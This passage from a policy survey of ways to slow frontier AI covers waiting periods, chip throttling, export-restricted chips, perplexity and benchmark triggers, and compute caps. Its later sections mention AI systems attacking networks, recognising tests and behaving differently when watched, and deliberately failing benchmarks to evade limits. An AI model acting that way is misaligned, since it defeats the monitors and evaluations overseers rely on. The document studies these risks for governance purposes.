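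Smaller research projects continued, so capabilities are delayed by much less than six weeks. Lifland's model gives a median delay of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. His estimate for the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI research became automated, is several times larger. A delayed pretraining run can start with better methods, whereas a waiting period keeps Anthropic from using its best model for research each time it has a new one. The two-or-three-day estimate leaves out the value of the security work, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the delay.

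### Whether anyone outside can check the calendar

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company supplies the only evidence for both the plan and the delay, and it decides when its safeguards are good enough. The 14 days have the same problem, because Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

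There is some independent reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors about it in the registration document for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. But the document described a delay of "more than a month" and can't show when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

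Outsiders can check when a model was finished if the company lets them in. METR learned when Anthropic had finished each of its unreleased models, which is information needed to check a waiting period. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to accept embedded evaluators, who would verify that safety controls work as described. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that companies are not yet giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Until evaluators can see which model each research job used, and can report violations without the company's permission, outsiders must take Anthropic's word that it follows the 14-day rule.

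## Slowing chips down: hardware throttling and speed limits

Throttling slows a chip no matter which model is running on it, so it doesn't require anyone to tell which model did each piece of research, as a waiting period does. It differs from a shutdown because the chip keeps working, and from a compute cap because it doesn't limit how much the chip can eventually compute. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposed ceiling on the speed of whole AI systems is covered later, with the caps.

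Fixed throttling means the manufacturer sells a chip with some part permanently slower than it could be. Dynamic throttling slows a chip while it runs and can restore full speed afterwards. US export rules have already led Nvidia to sell chips with fixed throttling. The most detailed design for dynamic throttling as an AI safety measure has so far run only in simulation.

### Restricting a chip's memory

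*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) proposes slowing a chip's memory instead of its arithmetic. Throttling the arithmetic units precisely would require redesigning the processor cores, and switching cores off would slow almost everything else the chip does.

Each core in a graphics processing unit has a small, very fast shared memory. All the cores also share a larger store, the L2 cache, which holds recently used data so that they don't have to fetch it from the slower main memory. The paper restricts these in four ways:

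- Cache size: the chip stops putting new data in part of the cache, so the cores have to go to main memory more often.
- Cache delay: a circuit holds each request to the cache for a set number of clock cycles before passing it on.
- Cache bandwidth: the cache may send at most one response in a set number of cycles.
- Shared-memory access: a core can normally read 32 banks of its shared memory at once, and a circuit lowers that number, to four at the deepest setting.

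These restrictions affect the two phases of a chatbot's work differently. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the words together. The chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits for any one piece of data, so a longer delay hardly matters. But it uses the same data many times, and a smaller cache forces it to keep reloading that data. When the model generates text, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip fetches a lot of data for each token and does little arithmetic with it, so an added delay leaves the chip idle. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same memory bottleneck in the systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

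The Princeton team tested the restrictions on a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020. They ran the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work, in the sizes that three real models use. They cut each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level, or lengthened the delay to up to eight times its normal length.

| Restriction at its deepest setting | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when generating text | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle, when reading |
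|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No figure |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, so even 10,680 of them are a tiny addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Shrinking the cache takes longest to work because old data stays there until new data replaces it. Even so, 80,000 cycles at the A100's clock speed last about 57 microseconds. (The paper's own figure of about 50 milliseconds appears to be a slip.)

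The team also ran six programs that were not language models, including scientific and graphics software. The memory restrictions slowed these far less, except for one simulation that also relies heavily on shared memory. A data centre could therefore throttle its AI work and leave most other jobs nearly unaffected. But the circuits would slow harmless AI models along with dangerous ones, since both perform the same multiplications.

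The results also depend on how many requests a server handles together. As batches grew, cache delay had less effect and the other restrictions had more, with the crossover at a batch size of roughly 512 to 1,024. If only cache delay were restricted, an operator could therefore avoid the slowdown by grouping more requests, as far as the chip's memory allowed. A regulator could apply several restrictions at once, though most pairs slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest.

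Nobody has built a chip with these circuits. The tests covered only inference, so the effect on a training run is unknown. Training, like prompt-reading, consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so it would probably respond the same way. But training also depends on links between thousands of chips, and the team simulated only one chip.

The paper also leaves open what should trigger the throttling. It suggests either a signed command from a trusted authority or a circuit that recognises dangerous behaviour, which would require a better understanding of how models work internally. It assumes that even an attacker with physical access to the chip cannot alter the circuits.

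The restrictions have to be built into a chip's design, so they would not affect chips already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a more ambitious device, which counts a chip's computations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. The Princeton circuits are simpler and might take less time to develop, but data centres would still have to replace their old chips. A firmware update could reach some existing chips sooner, according to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), but that design disables unlicensed chips rather than slowing them down.

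### What an 80% cut does to a task

The time a task takes on the same chips is:

new time = old time ÷ (1 − share of speed lost)

With an 80% loss of speed, a one-hour task takes 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours. But most tasks mix reading with generating. Suppose an AI agent spends 12 minutes of the hour reading and 48 generating. The longest cache delay mainly slows generating, so the task takes 12 ÷ 0.97 + 48 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 252 minutes, a little over four hours. The smallest cache mainly slows reading, so the task takes 12 ÷ 0.2 + 48 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 109 minutes, less than twice the original time. Because the slowdown depends on how the task's time is divided, whoever sets the restriction needs to know which phase takes longer.

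As with half-speed throttling, a developer can make up the lost time by using more chips, but only if it can divide the work among them. An 80% cut would require five times as many. Training divides well because different chips can process different parts of the data at the same time. After the cut, 100,000 chips could still finish the illustrative run in 145 days, while 20,000 would take almost two years. A company that serves millions of users can also spread their requests over more chips, although each user would wait longer for an answer.

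A single chain of reasoning is much harder to divide, because each token depends on the earlier ones. Developers can split the model across more chips, but the chips must then exchange results for every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, on a common type of 400-gigabit network, this exchange alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips could compute. They consider it too expensive to reach high speeds by adding hardware alone. Adding chips can therefore restore the total output of a group of AI agents more easily than it can restore the speed of any one agent. A developer automating its research could run five times as many slowed agents, but a project whose steps must be done in order would still take longer.

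A model gives the same answers on a throttled chip, only later. Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if they take five minutes to appear instead of one. Ma and colleagues still count a throttled system as less capable, because their definition of capability includes speed. Throttling helps more when an AI system is racing against people, for example when it is breaking into a network that its defenders are trying to secure. It can also lower the quality of answers indirectly, since many models reason better when they generate more text, and a slowed model generates less before a deadline. An operator might also switch to a smaller, faster model, which the Princeton team would count as a success.

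### The reduced chips Nvidia made for China

The US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China in October 2022 targeted both computing performance and the speed of the connections between chips, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market. The H800's links to neighbouring chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and it was slower at 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that matters more for scientific simulations than for AI. It was as fast as the H100 at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI training mostly uses.

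DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips and designed both the model and the training software around the slow links. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation. The software lets chips exchange data while they calculate, so they spend less time waiting on the links. DeepSeek also saved enough memory to avoid a way of splitting the model between chips that requires heavy communication.

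The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. Its cost estimate of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excludes earlier research and experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with similar or worse performance, needed 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s with full-speed links. The comparison doesn't show whether the slow links held DeepSeek back, because the two models differ in design and nobody has published a run of V3 on H100s.

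Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, so the reported total is plausible. The formulas can't show how much DeepSeek spent on earlier experiments. Other Chinese developers also trained on H800s. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 of them for the model ERNIE 4.5 and 512 for one stage of MiniMax-M1. The restrictions still hurt DeepSeek, whose chief executive said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem.

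The Princeton team argues that software cannot get around their restrictions because the programs they tested already adapt to whatever resources remain. DeepSeek, working with the H800, had time to go further and redesign the model itself. For instance, V3 can draft extra tokens with little computation and check them together, which eases the bottleneck of generating tokens one at a time, the same bottleneck that makes cache delay so effective. A permanent restriction might therefore weaken as engineers adapt to it, but they would have no time to adapt to a sudden one.

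Chip designers can adapt as well. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the best designs that the export limits allowed, and found some that read prompts 4% faster and generated text 27% faster than a restricted chip they used as a baseline. The US government had already had to tighten its rules in 2023 because companies were designing chips to fall just below the limits, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts. Nvidia then introduced another reduced chip, the H20. Its sales had fallen to about $50 million a quarter by late 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*

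US policy has since shifted from chips with reduced performance to older chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* (Tom's Hardware) describes the H200 as significantly faster than the H20. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (The Straits Times) notes that the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip by November 2026. The US approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

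Many of these chips never reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing was withholding import approval. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China. That generation includes the H20. Nvidia gave no reason and has not said whether the halt is permanent.

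Fixed throttling affects only developers who use the throttled chips. A study covered in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, despite the export ban. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* says DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

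### Slowing a suspect system or switching it off

Ma and colleagues argue that a shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, but that people will often be unsure what an AI system intends. A shutdown also stops every other program on the chip, so an operator may wait too long to use it. A milder measure could begin at the first suspicion and give people time to investigate.

How much time throttling gives defenders depends on how long the attack would take at full speed. If an AI system needs 30 minutes to break into a network, cutting chip speed by 80% stretches the attack to two and a half hours, which is enough for engineers who need two hours to respond. A ten-minute attack would still finish in 50 minutes, and only a shutdown would stop it in time.

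False alarms weaken the case for gradual control more than a detector's accuracy might suggest. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when data centres cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against evasion, and recognising dangerous behaviour is harder. Even if a detector of dangerous jobs were right 95% of the time, and ten of the 10,000 jobs it checked each day were dangerous, it would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

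If each alarm led to a half-hour check, a harmless job would lose 30 minutes of work in a shutdown, plus the time to restart. It would lose 24 minutes if its speed were cut by 80%, and only six if it were cut by 20%, but a 20% cut would let a dangerous system continue at four fifths of its speed. A restriction strong enough to contain a dangerous system therefore delays harmless users almost as much as a shutdown, although it spares them a restart and leaves most other programs running. An extreme slowdown is effectively a shutdown. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1% of their normal performance, so that a one-hour task would take more than four days.

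Anyone who can slow chips remotely can abuse that power. Ansari calls it "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. A small slowdown may be easier to abuse than a shutdown, because the owner of a chip that has lost 10% of its speed might blame a software fault. The Princeton design hides its controls from software so that an AI system can't bypass them, but this would also make it harder for an owner to prove interference. Requiring several countries to approve each use would reduce the risk of abuse, but waiting for their approval would lose most of the advantage of a circuit that takes effect in microseconds.

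The Princeton team criticises shutdown switches as a single point of failure, but dynamic throttling has a similar weakness if one authority controls every chip. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could slow every chip, or lift the speed limits when they should apply. An attacker who blocked the command to slow down would leave the chips at full speed. Chips could instead slow down whenever they stopped receiving permission to run, as in the RAND proposal, but then a failure at the licensing authority could slow every user's chips at once.

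## Entropy and perplexity as the signal that triggers a limit

The Princeton team left open what should trigger its throttling circuits. One candidate is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. "Entropy-based throttling" would mean slowing an AI system when its entropy passed a set level, but entropy can mean a model's uncertainty about its next word, the disorder of a whole system's behaviour or, in a related form, a model's average error in predicting text. Leading AI companies support only the last of these, and they want to use it to limit the development of models, not to slow chips.

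### Three things called entropy

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how uncertain an outcome is. If each possible outcome has probability p, then:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the outcomes. H is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With H in nats, e to the power H is the number of equally likely outcomes that would give the same uncertainty.

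A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39 nats, equivalent to four equally likely tokens. If it gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens. Lower entropy means the model is more confident in its prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong.

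The same formula can measure the variety in a system's behaviour. *Entropy Collapse* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, proposes giving an AI system a fixed set of prompts, grouping similar outputs and calculating the entropy from the share of outputs in each group. In an illustration with synthetic data, entropy falls from about 4.2 to 1.8, equivalent to going from 67 equally common kinds of output to six.

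Measuring a model's error requires a text in which the next token is already known. The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all N tokens in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

In *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, Dwarkesh explains −log p as the amount a model can learn from seeing the right answer, which grows as the probability p it gave that answer falls. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 nats and a perplexity of 4. Entropy and loss can differ sharply. If the model in the earlier example gives one token a probability of 97% and the correct token 1%, its entropy is 0.17 nats but its loss is 4.6 nats.

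### ENTRO-PULSE

The closest thing to a literal proposal for entropy-based throttling is ENTRO-PULSE, a preprint and software package that Samir Baladi released in April 2026. The preprint is on the Zenodo repository, which does not peer-review its contents. Baladi proposes that AI systems work in pulses separated by cooldowns, and EntropyLab (2026), his research programme, compares this to a heartbeat.

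A gating signal switches processing on and off. ENTRO-PULSE's *Technical Documentation · API Reference · Periodic Entropy Pulsing Framework* (2026) gives a formula for the duty cycle:

duty cycle = maximum duty cycle × e^(−Ψ ÷ (θ − Ψ))

Here Ψ measures how unstable the system has become, and θ is the level at which Baladi expects it to collapse. The project's sample code sets the maximum duty cycle at 70%. With that value, and θ set at 1 for illustration, the system would work 70% of the time when Ψ is 0, 26% when it is 0.5 and about 1% when it is 0.8. The cooldowns therefore grow longer as the system approaches collapse. Another equation keeps the pulses of several linked systems synchronized.

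Baladi reports 38.7% more sustained throughput than a system that runs continuously, and no collapses under sudden overload, compared with a collapse rate of 23.4% without pulsing. These results come from simulations, with 1,000 random trials for each condition. They are weak evidence about real AI systems, because the gain depends heavily on what the mathematical model assumes about cooldowns. According to the preprint:

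throughput relative to continuous running = 1 + cooldown efficiency × (1 − duty cycle) ÷ duty cycle

At a 70% duty cycle, a cooldown efficiency of 0.9 gives a gain of about 39%. If the efficiency stayed at 0.9, a system that worked only a tenth of the time would produce nine times as much as one that never stopped, which is implausible for any real computer.

ENTRO-PULSE is also meant to get more work out of AI systems. If Baladi's result held in practice, a government that made developers adopt ENTRO-PULSE would speed them up.

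### Whether entropy tracks danger

A model's uncertainty about its next token, measured as entropy, is a poor sign of danger. A model reciting a well-known recipe for a poison would have low entropy at almost every token, and so would a model copying out a tax form. A model writing a poem would have much higher entropy than either. An operator can also raise or lower entropy with the temperature setting, which makes the choice of words more or less random without changing what the model has learned.

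The variety of a system's outputs is not a much better signal. *Entropy Collapse* tests for collapse by checking whether interventions, such as more varied prompts, can restore the lost variety. It does not treat low entropy alone as proof, since a system's behaviour may narrow for a while and then recover. Variety is also a poor guide to danger, because a system stuck repeating itself may be harmless, while an AI agent that tries dozens of routes into a network shows plenty of variety.

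Prediction error is a better candidate for the trigger, because models that predict text more accurately tend to be more capable. But it can't control a chip from moment to moment, because when a model writes something new, there is no correct next token to measure its error against. Developers can measure the error only on a test text, so it is better suited to deciding whether they may build or use a more capable model.

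### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this kind of limit on 22 November 2026 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants AI developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers could move on to the next limit.

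He argues that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and that later training mainly draws them out. OpenAI has long tracked pretraining by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and Pachocki published the scores of its models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts some of the scores, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

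| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
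| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

A limit triggered by perplexity would avoid the main weakness of compute limits, because the perplexity score reflects gains from better methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason. The score also reflects these gains regardless of whether people or AI systems found the better method. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up.

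Developers could also predict when a model would reach a perplexity limit, because scaling laws let them forecast its loss and they can measure that loss throughout a training run. They could therefore stop before crossing the limit. With a limit based on hacking ability, they might discover a violation only after the model existed.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. thezvi adds that OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so the lower score may not have caused the jump in mathematics. A correlation between perplexity and ability could still support a limit, but it might weaken once developers had a reason to improve their models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

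The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki named no initial limit or starting date. He also named no body to enforce a limit. He expects new abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, but he does not propose that range as the limit. He wants shared rules for testing models in that range by the time anyone first uses them.

### The statement by Altman and Brockman

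Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They think the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

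The first principle goes further than Pachocki did. His limits would hold until monitoring improved, whereas Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Perplexity is an awkward measure of how far a model exceeds people, because neither document gives a human score on the same text. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 shows only that a model predicts OpenAI's code better.

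They also did not specify the number, the date or the enforcer. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that their plan relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wanted legislation in the proposal he published the same day. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

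The statement is still a large shift for OpenAI's leaders. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work anyway. A limit that developers can later pass demands less than a permanent stop, but while it is in force, someone still has to detect any developer that ignores it.

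Other companies have begun to respond. Microsoft published a score for MAI-2 Base, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has not published equivalent scores. thezvi urges it to, but suggests securities law may make this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

### Why the way a text is split changes the score

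Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 475 nats, but one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are about 6.7 and 10.8.

| | 250 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 475 nats | 475 nats |
| Loss per token | 1.9 nats | 2.375 nats |
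| Perplexity | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Loss per character, if the text has 1,000 characters | 0.475 nats | 0.475 nats |

The second model looks much worse only because it spreads the same loss over fewer tokens. Dividing the loss by the number of characters removes the difference, since both models read the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests a similar measure, bits per byte. In plain English text each character normally takes one byte, so both models would score 475 ÷ 0.693 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.69 bits per byte.

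If regulators used perplexity per token, a developer could avoid a limit by using longer tokens. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 on OpenAI's scale would score about 0.76 if its tokens were 10% longer on average and its total loss stayed the same. A limit triggered by scores below 0.70 would then no longer apply.

The problem may already affect OpenAI's published scores. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Microsoft avoided the problem by splitting text as OpenAI does and using OpenAI's test text, with permission. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman places close to the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

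### What a common unit would not fix

The choice of test text also affects the score. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on scientific papers. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. To evade a limit, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining, then teach the model to program after it passes the test. A mixture of texts from many fields would make this harder.

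Models may memorise a public test text and score better than they should, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores while the text is the company's private code. An independent body could hold its own secret texts, although it would need access to every developer's models to run the test. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small.

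More seriously, perplexity leaves out much of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi reads the graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the progress came from later training and from reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's score, the limit might have blocked GPT-4.5 while permitting the much more capable GPT-5.2. Developers that reached a perplexity limit today would have a strong incentive to put their computing power into later training and reasoning.

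Equal steps in the score also don't mean equal steps in capability. No model can predict a text perfectly, because some of it is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15% of the avoidable error if that minimum were 0.30, but 44% if it were 0.60. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Regulators who spaced their limits evenly could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability between checks.

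A developer could also make its model appear worse than it is. If it mixed the model's predictions with random guesses, giving random tokens 7% of the probability, the score would rise by up to 0.07, enough to turn 0.69 into 0.76. An inspector who saw only the predictions might miss this, but one who could run the model directly would get the true score. The inspector would need the model as it was at the end of pretraining, because later training can make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text.

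### A benchmark index as the trigger

The main alternative to perplexity is to test what finished models can do. Epoch AI's index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so it can still compare models after they master some of the tests. Unlike perplexity, it captures gains from reasoning and later training. Outsiders can also test a released model without seeing its parameters or the company's code, although a limit on development would have to cover unreleased models too.

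Benchmark scores depend heavily on how people run the tests. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model, with access to a programming tool, solved 32% of the problems on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Benchmarks also cover only the skills that someone thought to test. When it previewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A fall in perplexity can show that a model has improved before anyone knows which new skills the improvement will bring, but it can't show whether any of those skills are dangerous.

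Like perplexity, an index has no natural unit of capability. It can usually rank two models, but a five-point gain may mean a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. With either measure, a regulator would therefore have to decide what dangers to expect at each score.

Benchmarks are probably easier than perplexity for a model to fail on purpose. A finished model can recognise a test and give wrong answers, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. Developers now compete for high scores, but they would have a reason to encourage deliberate failure if a high score stopped their work. Auditors could look for hidden ability by training the model further on the tested skills, as the AI Futures Project suggests for waiting periods. Measuring perplexity requires only the probabilities that a model assigns to an existing text, so the model has less opportunity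 to choose a wrong answer, though its developer can still tamper with the result.

A limit that applied when either measure reached its threshold would be harder to evade than one based on perplexity or benchmarks alone. A model improved through reasoning would reach the benchmark threshold, and one that underperformed on benchmarks might still reach the perplexity threshold. Both OpenAI proposals call for measurements besides perplexity, but neither specifies them or explains what should happen when the measurements conflict.

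Developers would also need a test for when they may exceed the limit. One test would be to hide harmful actions in an AI agent's work and count how many a monitor catches. But a model that recognises the test, as Astra often recognised its tests, may behave differently in real work. If the test makes monitoring look better than it is, developers could exceed the limit at the level of capability where it was supposed to stop them.

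## Caps on training runs and computing clusters

Unlike a perplexity limit, which requires someone to measure a model, a compute cap can apply before the model exists, because a developer can calculate from its chips and schedule how much computation a training run will take. The main proposals set caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and they also differ on what to count.

### Miotti and Wasil's two thresholds

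*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) was addressed to the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit. It proposed a "moratorium threshold", above which only a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could develop AI systems. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Regulation would start at a lower "danger threshold", and work below that would continue as before. To train a model between the two thresholds, a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low.

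Miotti and Wasil recommend starting the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP, which they describe as around the size of ChatGPT. MAGIC would adjust the figure as methods improved. Their draft treaty, written alongside the paper, sets the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP. They concede that experts do not yet know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If regulators required evidence of safety, they could approve almost nothing between the two thresholds, and the effective cap would be 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the moratorium threshold.

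The treaty's definitions count only 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train models with less precise numbers, so a literal reading would leave most of their computation uncounted. The treaty also bans possessing or using systems above the moratorium threshold, which would oblige governments to remove models that people have already downloaded.

MAGIC's exemption would end the race between companies by moving the most advanced work into a single institution, which is the centralized control that critics such as LeCun fear. The authors hoped that one major country would quickly adopt a national cap and that most leading AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but neither happened.

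### Aguirre's ceilings on computation and speed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The total computation behind any AI output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence. He doubts they would stop AGI and relies on legal liability and licensing for that.

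He wants the US government to begin by telling companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. The US, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate the creation of an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better methods, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

Under the rules in the essay's *Appendixes*, the total includes every computation that could have changed the output, so the total for a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) includes the original model's computation. Discarded trial models are excluded, so a developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best one and stay within the cap, despite using nine times the permitted amount overall.

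The speed ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. At a tenth of their peak speed, those chips could generate about 135 million tokens a second, enough for two million copies of the model to write 67 tokens a second each. The ceiling would rule out an extremely large or fast system, but a company could still run an automated research staff far bigger than its human one. It could also try to claim that groups of copies were separate systems, although Aguirre intends the limit to cover all the connected parts of a system together.

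### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

Their full draft agreement (2025) bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site US and Chinese inspectors and may use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

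Under a separate hardware rule, anyone whose cluster has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The draft agreement sets the threshold to fit the training limits. On optimistic assumptions about efficiency, the owner of an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could break the approval rule, which starts at 10^22 operations, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the outright ban at 10^24.

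The agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer gains nothing by training with less precise numbers. A technical body would run the system and could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. A council, initially made up of the US and China, would oversee that body, and each country would have a veto. The head of the technical body could change the limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either country could keep an outdated cap in place.

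### The caps beside real training runs

The last row of the table applies each cap to the illustrative 145-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

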